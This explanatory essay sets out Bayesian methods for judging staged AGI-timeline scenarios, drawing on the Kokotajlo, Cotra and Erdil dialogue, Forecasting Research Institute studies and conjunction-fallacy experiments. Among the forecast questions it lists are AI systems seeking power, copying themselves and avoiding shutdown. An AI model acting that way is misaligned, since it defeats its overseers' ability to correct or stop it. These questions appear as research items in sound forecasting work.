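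Cotra and Erdil's underlying disagreement is about whether an AI that can do machine learning research can also do everything else. Cotra thought an AI could do the research without being able to do everything else. She expected the first AI engineers to have something like instincts for coding, as grizzly bears have for catching salmon, and to remain awkward at tasks outside their training, but she didn't think this would stop them from speeding up research. Erdil didn't expect to see a system that automated research but could not take over a lab's other work, and said that seeing one would put him far below 95%.

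Splitting the stage in two would show this. In the first part, the AI designs and runs machine learning experiments while human managers choose the goals. In the second, the same AI takes over work it was not specially trained for, such as hiring staff or negotiating for computer chips. If Erdil changed his forecast only at the second part, the group would know that he had doubted the breadth of AI's abilities more than its capacity for research.

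### How to spot a stage that restates the outcome

Stage 5, as Erdil read it, restates the outcome. Such a stage always produces many bits, because once it is true, the outcome is almost certainly true too. But a forecaster learns very little from it about what their timeline depends on. It is also useless as a warning, because it comes at about the same time as AGI.

To check whether a stage merely restates the outcome, the forecaster can describe a world in which the stage has happened but the outcome is still false at the deadline. If the only counterexamples are about definitions, the stage restates the outcome. Stage 4 has an easy counterexample. Millions of people could use an excellent assistant in 2025, but its abilities could level off the next year because the company runs out of useful training data or cannot get enough chips. In the narrow version of stage 5, the AI could run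 experiments all day and still be unable to do most other office jobs. For the version Erdil had in mind, it is hard to describe such a world without arguing about the meaning of "AGI".

The Bayes factor can be used to check whether a jump in a forecast is plausible. Its numerator, P(S | H), cannot be more than 1, so if the factor is *k*, the stage can have a probability of at most 1/*k* if the outcome does not happen. Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% is a factor of about 44. To be consistent, he must think that if stages 1 to 4 happen and AGI does *not* arrive by 2027, the chance of stage 5 arriving on schedule is at most about 2.3%. That is believable if the AI does all the work of an AI company, but it is a very confident claim if the AI only does machine learning research. A forecaster who hesitates to make that claim should reconsider the original jump.

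A large jump can still be legitimate if the forecaster believes the stage leads to the outcome so reliably that almost nothing could prevent it. To check that the stage doesn't just restate the outcome, the group can ask when AGI arrives in the worlds the forecaster has in mind. Kokotajlo put it about six months after stage 5 in his story, which leaves a causal step for others to dispute. If the forecaster answers that AGI already exists at that stage, the group should either remove the stage from the comparison or narrow it until the outcome could still fail to happen.

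It also helps if forecasters write a sentence next to each credence saying what they took the stage to mean. Erdil explained his reading of stage 5 only because someone questioned it. When participants returned to the scenario years later, he told Habryka and colleagues that he couldn't remember how he had interpreted stage 4.

### What one stage contributes

Bayes' theorem shows exactly how far Kokotajlo's rule holds, that the least likely parts of a story are roughly the most informative. Write S for the current stage and E for all the earlier stages together. Then

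P(H | S, E) = P(H | E) × P(S | H, E) ÷ P(S | E)

Dividing both sides by P(H | E) and taking logarithms gives the contribution of the stage:

log P(H | S, E) − log P(H | E) = log P(S | H, E) − log P(S | E)

The left side is the change in the forecaster's log credence. The second term on the right, −log P(S | E), measures surprise, and is larger the less likely the forecaster thought the stage was. The first term is the correction that Kokotajlo's rule leaves out. It is the log of the probability that the stage would occur if AGI were going to arrive by the deadline, so it is zero or negative.

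The probability a forecaster gave a stage therefore limits how far its occurrence can raise their credence in AGI by the deadline. A stage they thought 50% likely can at most double that credence, and one they thought 90% likely can raise it by at most a ninth, for instance from 45% to 50%. The credence rises by the full amount only if the stage is certain to occur in every world where AGI arrives by the deadline.

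Adding an irrelevant detail shows how this happens. Suppose a forecaster has a 20% credence in AGI by 2027. They think there is a 60% chance that some company will release a general-purpose assistant in the third quarter of 2024, or 80% if AGI is coming by 2027. The release would multiply their credence by 80/60, raising it from 20% to about 27%. Now suppose the scenario names the company, and the forecaster thinks five companies are equally likely to be first, whether or not AGI is coming by 2027. The two probabilities fall to 12% and 16%. The stage is now a fifth as likely, but the ratio is the same, so it would still raise their credence to about 27%. The company's name, like the Vance victory in *AI 2027*, makes the stage more surprising without adding evidence about when AGI will arrive.

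Erdil gave a real example when discussing stage 5. He did not expect an AI that automated research but could not do a lab's other work. By Kokotajlo's rule, seeing such a system should change his forecast a lot, but Erdil said he might hardly change it.

A stage can lower a forecaster's credence in AGI by the scenario's date if the stage is less likely when AGI is coming by then than when it isn't. A long chip shortage, for example, might be very surprising, but it would probably lower the forecaster's credence even though the scenario ends in AGI.

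People can also agree that an event is surprising but disagree about the first term, P(S | H, E). In the comments on the dialogue by Habryka and colleagues, Cotra wrote that the significance of not having good personal assistants in 2024 depended on whether someone had thought superintelligence by 2027 would require them by then. She said many people strongly believed this, Kokotajlo hardly believed it at all, and she was somewhere in the middle. When two people argue about how much a stage matters, it is often quicker to ask each of them for P(S | H, E) than to keep discussing how unlikely the stage is.

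The formula also gives something the participants never stated, an upper limit on how likely they thought each stage was. The limit is their credence before the stage divided by their credence after it. At stage 4, Erdil's credence doubles from 15% to 30%, so he cannot consistently have thought that stage 4 was more than 50% likely once stages 1 to 3 had happened. The same calculation gives a limit of 67% for Cotra and 78% for Kokotajlo. Their actual estimates could have been much lower. If a forecaster is surprised by their own limit, one of the numbers is mistaken.

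### Log credence and bits

The formula for a stage's contribution uses credence, while the table of bits uses odds, so stages can rank differently on the two scales. Kokotajlo's credence rises by a factor of 1.30 at stage 2 and 1.29 at stage 4, so the two stages contribute almost equally in log credence, but stage 4 contributes about twice as much in bits.

The reason is that bits compare worlds where AGI arrives by the deadline with worlds where it does not:

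bits = log₂ P(S | H, E) − log₂ P(S | not H, E)

The other formula replaces P(S | not H, E) with P(S | E), which is an average over worlds with and without AGI, weighted by the forecaster's current credence. When that credence is low, nearly all the weight is on the worlds without AGI, so the two measures are close. Erdil's update at stage 2 exactly doubles his credence and is 1.1 bits. When the credence is high, it has little room to rise however strong the evidence is. Kokotajlo's move from 90% to 95% multiplies his credence by only 1.06 but is also 1.1 bits.

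Bits are better for comparing the strength of evidence at different stages or for different people. Log credence shows how surprise limits an update, and it can include stage 6. Its contributions over the whole scenario add up to the distance from the starting credence to 100%, which is one doubling for Kokotajlo, 2.3 for Cotra and 4.1 for Erdil. Neither scale accounts for how likely a stage is to happen, which matters when deciding which events to watch.

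### Order and bundled details

How far a stage moves a forecaster depends on the stages before it. Kokotajlo described stage 3 as the same as stage 1 all over again, with an even bigger and better model. By then a participant has already seen one such model become a popular assistant, so another is less informative than it would have been at the start. If two stages are evidence for the same thing, such as steady returns from larger models, most of the change in the forecast is attributed to the earlier one. A late stage can therefore contribute few bits even if the event would be important by itself. Asking the forecaster what they would believe if they had seen only that event would show whether it is.

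Stage 4 combines mass use of an assistant, continual learning and claims of doubled productivity among AI researchers. Nobody said which of these mattered to them, so Kokotajlo's 1.9-bit update can only be attributed to the stage as a whole. A group could instead reveal the details one at a time and ask for a credence after each. Suppose Kokotajlo had said that doubled productivity alone would take him from 70% to 85%, and the rest of the stage from there to 90%. Productivity would then account for 1.3 of his 1.9 bits, and the group would know to define that part most carefully. Since the result depends on which detail comes first, it is worth repeating the questions in a different order for the one or two stages with the largest updates.

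## Choosing which events to watch

A stage that would provide many bits of evidence if it happened may have only a 1-in-50 chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster learns almost nothing. Anyone with time to follow only a few questions needs a measure that accounts for both possible answers.

### Value of information

The usual measure is *value of information*. In decision analysis, according to LessWrong's *Value of Information*, the term means how much an answer allows someone to improve a decision. Forecasters also use it for how much they expect an answer to change a forecast, which is the meaning here. An answer can change a forecast without improving a decision. For example, if a student would choose the same degree whether the probability of AGI by 2030 was 20% or 30%, an answer that moves their forecast from 20% to 30% doesn't help them choose.

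Suppose C is a yes-or-no question. A forecaster gives P(C), the chance that the answer is yes, and P(H | C), their credence in AGI by the deadline if it is. Their credence if the answer is no follows from these, because the two possible credences have to average out to the starting one:

P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not C) × P(H | not C)

The size of a move from credence *p* to credence *q* is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

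D(q, p) = q × log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Imagine a rule that scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. D is how much better a forecaster who now believes *q* expects to score by reporting *q* instead of *p*. The value of information is the average over the two answers:

Value of information = P(C) × D(P(H | C), P(H)) + P(not C) × D(P(H | not C), P(H))

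If the forecaster's numbers are consistent, this is also the *mutual information* between C and H, the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits of uncertainty removed, not doublings of the odds. It is zero if neither answer would change the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, gives the example of someone who sees a 15% chance of a deadly cyberattack by 2030 but would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attack happened.

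Suppose a forecaster has a 20% credence in AGI by some year and is considering three events that might happen in the next twelve months. In event A, a leading AI company replaces its whole research staff with AI. In event B, a controlled trial finds that AI halves the time researchers need for their work. In event C, a company trains a model much larger than any before it. The probabilities are invented.

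| Event | Chance of happening | Credence if it happens | Credence if it doesn't | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 90% | 18.6% | 0.034 bits |
| B | 50% | 32% | 8% | 0.069 bits |
| C | 90% | 22% | 2% | 0.024 bits |

For event A, the move up to 90% yields 1.65 bits and the move down to 18.6% yields 0.0009 bits. The average is 0.02 × 1.65 + 0.98 × 0.0009, or 0.034 bits. For event B, the moves yield 0.058 and 0.080 bits, and the average is 0.069 bits. Event B is therefore about twice as informative as event A, although it would never raise the forecast above 32%.

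Nearly all the value of watching event C comes from the 10% chance that it doesn't happen. If it did happen, the forecaster would hardly change the forecast, so someone who asks only "what would you think if this stage came true?" would dismiss it.

Averaging the movement in percentage points, without logarithms, is not a valid way to measure information. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that there is no decision for which the plain distance between beliefs equals the value of learning something, but that there is one for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaging percentage points would give 12 for B, 3.6 for C and 2.8 for A, which would put C ahead of A.

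Event A's low score depends on its 2% probability, which the forecaster can't know precisely. At 4%, it would score as high as event B. It helps to estimate how often each event would precede AGI in the worlds where AGI arrives by the deadline. This is 9% for event A (2% × 90% ÷ 20%) and 80% for event B. A rare event can be worth watching if much of the forecaster's credence in the outcome depends on it.

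### The conditional trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute used this measure to look for better questions about AI risk. The outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, which lasted about an hour each.

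Each interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction. They then listed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise their estimate a lot. They chose the best one and, supposing it had happened, gave a new estimate. Keeping that assumption, they repeated the process for a later date, and then for a third. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram of events that shows how much each would change the probability of the outcome. One path through it is much like a dated scenario, except that the author picks each stage for what they would learn from it.

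The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters first screened the questions, spending about a minute on each. They later spent around 20 minutes per question on a smaller set, estimating the chance of each event and the chance of extinction if it happened. In the end, they rated 13 of the study's questions this way, along with 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

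Raw value of information is awkward for comparing people. Someone who puts extinction at one in a million is already almost certain, so no question can be worth much to them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide by the most that anyone with the same starting estimate could learn. With U for the outcome and *c* for the event, the formula in their fourth appendix is:

Percentage of maximum = 100 × [P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))] ÷ entropy of U

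where

entropy of U = −P(U) × log₂ P(U) − P(not U) × log₂ P(not U)

*Entropy* is the forecaster's total uncertainty about U, so a question that settled U completely would score 100%. A forecaster with a 20% credence has an entropy of 0.72 bits. In the example above, event A scores 4.7%, event B 9.5% and event C 3.3%.

The first five rows below are the superforecasters' top-rated questions from the interviews, and the last two are the best from the platforms.

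| Event | Deadline | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million deaths that nobody intended, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
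| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be practical and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | 2027 | 0.28% |
| An AI passes the Turing test set for a well-known bet | 2030 | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

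The comparison favours the interview questions in two ways. People on forecasting platforms often choose questions because the events themselves matter, and they were not trying to find informative ones. Most of the interview questions had also passed a screening that involved the same superforecasters, while the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. The study is reasonable evidence that people find more informative questions when they look for them, but a group that looked for an hour without the interviews might do nearly as well.

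With eight people, one unusual answer can also change a ranking. The second-highest score, 3.55%, comes mostly from a single superforecaster who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For that person, the question scored 25% of the maximum because the event accounted for half of their estimated extinction risk. The other seven people's scores average about 0.5%. Using that score for the question would lower the average for the interview questions due by 2030 from about 1.2% to 0.8%, still far above the roughly 0.1% for the platform questions. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant, so the table's order is not very reliable.

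The forecasts were difficult to make. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction was 0.25%, and people have little practice at telling such a small probability from one twice as large. Many at first gave inconsistent answers, rating the event and extinction together as more likely than extinction alone. Value of information also measures how much people *say* they would change their forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking them again once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether their forecasts change as they predicted.

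Scores for single questions also can't be added up. To see how the answers affected the forecast together, the researchers asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no for four of the highest-rated questions. Seven replied. If all four events happened, they would put the probability of extinction at 10.7 times their starting estimate, and if none did, at 0.3 times. Between the main survey and this one, two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their starting estimates. The researchers thought recent events or the exercise itself might explain this.

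### Questions that would bring people closer together

McCaslin and colleagues use a second measure, *value of discrimination*, to find questions that would reduce a disagreement. It is two people's present disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer, and it is negative if they should expect to disagree more.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for questions that would score well on both measures. Their project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It included 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and talked online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned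 participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion contributed little even to the concerned group's change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well.

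One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Many sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. Yet for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned person, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

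The two groups had little in common on other questions. The concerned group learned most from questions about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended, while the sceptics learned most from those about lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. At least half the people in each group had a question that scored at least 5% to 10% of the maximum, about the same as events A and B. For example, a concerned participant whose estimate is 25% might give an event a 20% chance, and expect to lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't.

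The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary that when people disagree a lot, a single question is unlikely to bring them much closer, because if one could, they would already disagree less. The averaging rule for credences makes part of this precise. If two people agree on how likely a yes is, each expects their own credence to stay the same on average, so the expected gap between them in percentage points can't shrink. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. That would help to explain why questions due by 2030 did so little to narrow the disagreement here.

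Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were also weak cruxes. A likely reason is that both sides already expected powerful AI eventually. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work, judged by cognitive performance, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Early progress towards something both sides expect is weak evidence about whether it will be catastrophic. They disagreed much more about what would follow, including when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, for which the median date was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group.

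For each group, a more surprising and highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Such changes are easy to track and may give useful warning, but they are a poor way to find out what a forecast depends on, because they don't show what the peers have learned.

Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists a peer-reviewed article on the project in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The lack of convergence is not unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, and the most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. All the scholars had completed their projects, so the survey leaves out projects that broke down.

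### From AI risk to AI timelines

The formulas apply to any yes-or-no outcome, including AGI by a given year. They should be easier to use for AGI timelines than for extinction risk, because most people can choose between 20% and 40% for AGI by a given year more confidently than between 0.1% and 0.2% for extinction.

The rankings for extinction risk do not carry over to timeline forecasts. One platform question in the conditional trees study asked whether AI would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. The superforecasters gave this a 53% chance, but on average a yes would have left their estimate of extinction unchanged, and the question scored 0.14%. For a forecast of AGI by 2040, the same question would be nearly identical to the outcome being forecast. Capabilities and economic effects that were weak cruxes for catastrophe by 2100 could likewise be strong ones for AGI by 2030,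 when people disagree about how fast AI will progress.

Both studies suggest expecting little from any single early question. In the conditional trees study, the experts' average score was 5.9% for questions due in 2040 or later and 0.63% for those due by 2030 (p = .043). Early events should be worth more when the outcome is nearer, because less can happen between them and the deadline. Later stages of a scenario will still usually score higher than early ones, but they leave less time to act on the answer, so it makes sense to keep at least one early question even if its score is lower.

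The wording of a question can reverse the direction of an update. In the conditional trees study, experts said they would worry more if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life. In the adversarial collaboration, participants from much the same group said they would worry less if AI caused a series of worsening disasters, mostly because they expected society to respond. In a reply to a reader, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the wording might explain the difference, though only four to six experts had answered each question in the first study. Timeline forecasts have a similar problem. A serious AI accident might show that AI is more capable than people thought, but it might also lead governments to slow development. Asking about the accident and the response separately would keep the two effects from cancelling out.

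### Cutting a scenario to three to five questions

A scenario with six stages can contain 15 or 20 events. The steps below reduce them to a few questions. The steps are based partly on the two studies, but nobody has tested them as a whole.

1. Write each event as a yes-or-no question with a deadline, and remove any that restate the outcome. Add events that would make AGI by the deadline less likely, because a story of success tends to leave them out. McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees leaned towards dramatic, unlikely events, so it is worth asking for duller ones too. A language model may help. In a small test that *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes, people rated questions from a specially trained GPT-3.5 as more informative on average than those written by the human participants, without knowing which were which.

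2. Spend a minute on each question and write down P(C) and P(H | C). In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Cotra gave only the second of these, so nobody can work out the value of information from their answers. Then calculate P(H | not C) and check that it looks right. If it doesn't, one of the numbers has to change, and it may be the starting credence. *The promise of conditional forecasting* gives the example of someone who starts at 10%, thinks through a related event, and finds that their answers imply 13%.

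3. Calculate the value of information and keep the best eight or so, plus one low-scoring question chosen at random as a check on the quick estimates. In a group, everyone should answer for themselves. In the conditional trees study, colleagues who knew the experts' views well stood in for them in the screening, and for the 2030 questions their ratings ran opposite to the experts' own. A question picked at random from the bottom half later came second with the experts. (The code in *The promise of conditional forecasting* uses base-10 logarithms, so its results need multiplying by 3.32 to give bits.)

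4. Give each remaining question about 20 minutes, and adjust thresholds that make the answer almost certain. If a forecaster is 97% sure that AI will manage some task by the end of next year, a harder task or an earlier date will usually be more informative. McCaslin and colleagues changed thresholds for the same reason.

5. Take the question with the highest score, then add the one that would teach the most to someone who already knew the first answer. Suppose two questions each have the same numbers as event B. If they always have the same answer, the pair is worth 0.069 bits, no more than either one alone. If they are related only through whether AGI is coming, the pair is worth 0.13 bits. Two yeses would then take the forecaster from 20% to 47%, and two noes to 3%. The easiest test is to ask for a credence after each of the four combinations of answers. If the second answer makes no difference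 once the first is known, drop that question.

6. Stop at three to five. Three questions have 8 combinations of answers, four have 16 and five have 32, which is already more than most people can think about carefully. A group should check that every member has at least one question that would move them, and should include one whose answer they expect differently. It can also be useful to answer the questions that someone else chose. According to *The promise of conditional forecasting*, two questions may seem redundant to one person and separate to another because they divide up the world differently.

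Events like A, which are unlikely but would change almost everything, can go on a separate list. The Forecasting Research Institute calls them "red and green flags". Someone needs to notice if one happens, but they don't need regular forecasts or research.

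## How probable the whole scenario is

The credences that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave for each stage of the 2023 scenario don't depend on how likely those stages are to happen. A reader can be almost certain that AGI would follow if a scenario happened, even if they are almost certain it won't happen.

### The conjunction rule

A scenario comes true only if every part of it does. Any future in which events A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens, so

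P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

By the *conjunction rule*, a story is at most as probable as its least probable part, whether or not its events are related. Adding a detail can never make it more probable. Lifland gave the AI systems' goals in *AI 2027* a probability of perhaps 20% at most, so he could not consistently give the whole scenario more than that.

The probabilities of the parts don't settle the probability of the whole. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of five stages is 90% likely. If the stages would all fail in the same circumstances, the whole story is also 90% likely. If no two of them would ever fail together, the five 10% risks add up and the story is only 50% likely. If the stages are independent, it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To get the right answer, the forecaster has to estimate each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then multiply:

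P(S₁, …, S₅) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(S₅ | S₁, …, S₄)

### Why detail makes a story convincing

People often judge a detailed story more likely than the same story with fewer details. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of the students, although it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

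Their experiments with forecasts are closer to scenario writing. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together, so the longer story seemed more than three times as likely.

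The effect was smaller for a 30% drop in American oil consumption. Forecasters gave the drop a probability of 0.22% by itself, and 0.36% when it was combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people think of a price rise anyway when they imagine such a drop. If so, a detail does most to make a story convincing when it supplies a cause the reader had not thought of.

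*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on this experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that each group saw only one version of the question. Nobody could therefore have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", the way someone might read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Yudkowsky invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

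According to Tversky and Kahneman, people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely the two are together. The first probability is higher, and it pulls up their estimate of the second. Anyone using a dated scenario is particularly at risk, because the exercise consists of estimating P(H | S) repeatedly. A participant who has just said that AGI would be 90% likely after stage 4 already has a high number in mind, so it is probably safer to estimate the probability of the whole scenario before answering the conditional questions.

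The experiments show that the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth. The analysts who saw the short version may have gone too low because an invasion of Poland hadn't occurred to them, in which case the longer story corrected an oversight. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because this favours outcomes that come from a sequence of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. The absence of AGI by 2027 is an outcome of the second kind, since a war, a chip shortage or a stubborn flaw in the models could each prevent AGI, and no single story would include all of them.

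Two participants in the 2023 dialogue had similar worries. Cotra told Habryka and colleagues that Kokotajlo sometimes seemed to go from seeing how something could be done to expecting it within a few years. She thought this was a poor way to predict what would happen. Erdil said people could tell compelling stories both for and against a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 or 20 years, and he found it hard to judge how much either story should convince him.

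Asking for counts instead of percentages reduces the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. The share was 25% when students were asked for the number of men out of 100, and 11% when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

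The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further and argued that many such biases disappear when questions are asked about frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's wider research programme but not with his attempt to discredit the original findings. In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who defended the claim, tested it in an adversarial collaboration with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They still found conjunction errors with some frequency questions.

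The frequency wording takes no extra work, so a scenario group may as well use it. The organiser can ask, "Out of 100 futures that start from today, in how many does stage 1 happen? In how many of those does stage 2 happen too?" Participants would find it hard to give the two stages together a higher number than stage 1 alone.

### Splitting a possibility into parts

Splitting one possibility into several can also raise its estimated probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. In one experiment, participants gave an average probability of 58% that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Others gave averages of 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. Tversky and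 Koehler call listing the parts of a hypothesis *unpacking*. In their theory, unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

Later experiments have found exceptions. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hated some types of pets. The students' estimates for such questions averaged 56%. Adding a typical example, as in "tarantulas or some other types of pets", barely changed the average, to 57%. Adding an untypical one, such as horses, lowered it to 45%. Hadjichristidis and colleagues concluded that the increase support theory predicts is not robust.

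Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, also found in six studies that more detail can make an event seem less likely, especially when the details already come to mind easily. They attribute this to longer descriptions being harder to take in. By contrast, *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) calls the original effect robust and reports that unpacking increased people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel. Whether detail raises or lowers an estimate therefore seems to depend on which parts the description names. A reader may find a scenario more likely when it describes familiar stages, such as bigger models and better assistants, and less likely when it describes strange ones.

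For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan, including some in which Quebec left Canada. As they imagined more ways for each outcome to happen, they raised its probability, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. The effect was strongest among the experts he called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and had generally been his better forecasters. He found no compensating gain in accuracy.

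A group that reads several AI scenarios in one afternoon could easily make the same mistake. To guard against it, each participant can divide the future into periods, including "later or never", and assign each a probability of AGI arriving then, totalling 100%. Anyone who wants to raise their probability of AGI by 2030 after reading a vivid story then has to decide which other period's probability to lower.

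### A ceiling from the forecaster's own numbers

The limit that a forecaster's credences before and after a stage place on its probability also applies to several stages at once. With S for stages 1 to 5 together and H for AGI by 2027, it is

P(S) ≤ P(H) ÷ P(H | S)

Kokotajlo started at 50% and would have been at 95% after stage 5, so to be consistent he could have given the five stages at most a 53% chance (50 ÷ 95). The same calculation gives a maximum of 23% for Cotra (20 ÷ 87) and 6% for Erdil (6 ÷ 95). Superintelligent AGI exists in stage 6, so the maximum for all six stages is each person's starting probability.

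Actual probabilities are probably far lower. To reach his ceiling, Kokotajlo would have to believe that every future with AGI by 2027 passes through all five stages. Suppose he thought that only a fifth of those futures did. By Bayes' theorem,

P(S) = P(H) × P(S | H) ÷ P(H | S) = 0.50 × 0.20 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.105

The story would then be about 10% likely, and he would still have 40 of his 50 percentage points on AGI arriving by 2027 another way. If he learned only that the story would fail at some point, his credence in AGI by 2027 would fall to 0.40 ÷ 0.895, or 45%. So the scenario could be 90% likely to be wrong, and learning that it was wrong would still lower the forecast it illustrates by only five points.

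Critics who show that a scenario is unlikely have therefore not yet shown that its date is. They get further by attacking a step that nearly all the other routes need too. If C is such a step, the same rule, with C in the place of H and H in the place of S, gives a ceiling on the outcome:

P(H) ≤ P(C) ÷ P(C | H)

Suppose a critic thinks that 95% of futures with AGI by 2027 require AI systems to get much better at transferring skills by the end of 2025, and gives that improvement a 10% chance. The critic can then give AGI by 2027 at most about a 10.5% chance. If only 30% of those futures require the improvement, the maximum rises to about 33%, so the same doubt about transfer limits the forecast much less.

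### The most likely year and the median

A scenario's date can be unlikely even if its author chose the most likely year. Lifland told AXRP that basically everyone on the *AI 2027* team, not just Kokotajlo, saw 2027 as close to the most likely year for the intelligence explosion. Yet Lifland's median for AGI when the scenario was published was 2031, three years later than Kokotajlo's, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

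The table shows how a forecaster could hold both views. The probabilities are invented, with the mode in 2027 and the median in 2031.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (from April) | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 7% | 9% |
| 2027 | 12% | 21% |
| 2028 | 10% | 31% |
| 2029 | 8% | 39% |
| 2030 | 7% | 46% |
| 2031 | 6% | 52% |
| 2032–2035 | 14% | 66% |
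| 2036–2050 | 17% | 83% |
| After 2050 or never | 17% | 100% |

This forecaster considers no single year more likely than 2027 for the arrival of AGI, but gives a 79% probability that it arrives later or never. A delay of a year or two beyond the story's 2027 date would therefore not be surprising.

The mode also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. If the table used three-year periods, 2028–2030 would be the most likely at 25%, ahead of 2025–2027 at 21%, but the median would still fall in 2031. The median is therefore better for comparing forecasts. Comparing a mode from one date with a median from another is worse than comparing two modes or two medians. The AI Futures Project gives an example from the Washington Post, which compared the date in *AI 2027* with a median that Kokotajlo gave later. His median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* was published, so the comparison made his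 forecast appear to have moved about a year further than it had.

The same problem can arise within a scenario. Suppose each of five stages has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking eighteen. If the author chooses the most likely length for every stage, the scenario reaches AGI in 30 months. But if the stages are independent, the chance of all five being that quick is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The median outcome has two slow stages and takes 54 months, so the scenario reaches AGI two years before the author's own median, even though the choice at each stage was reasonable.

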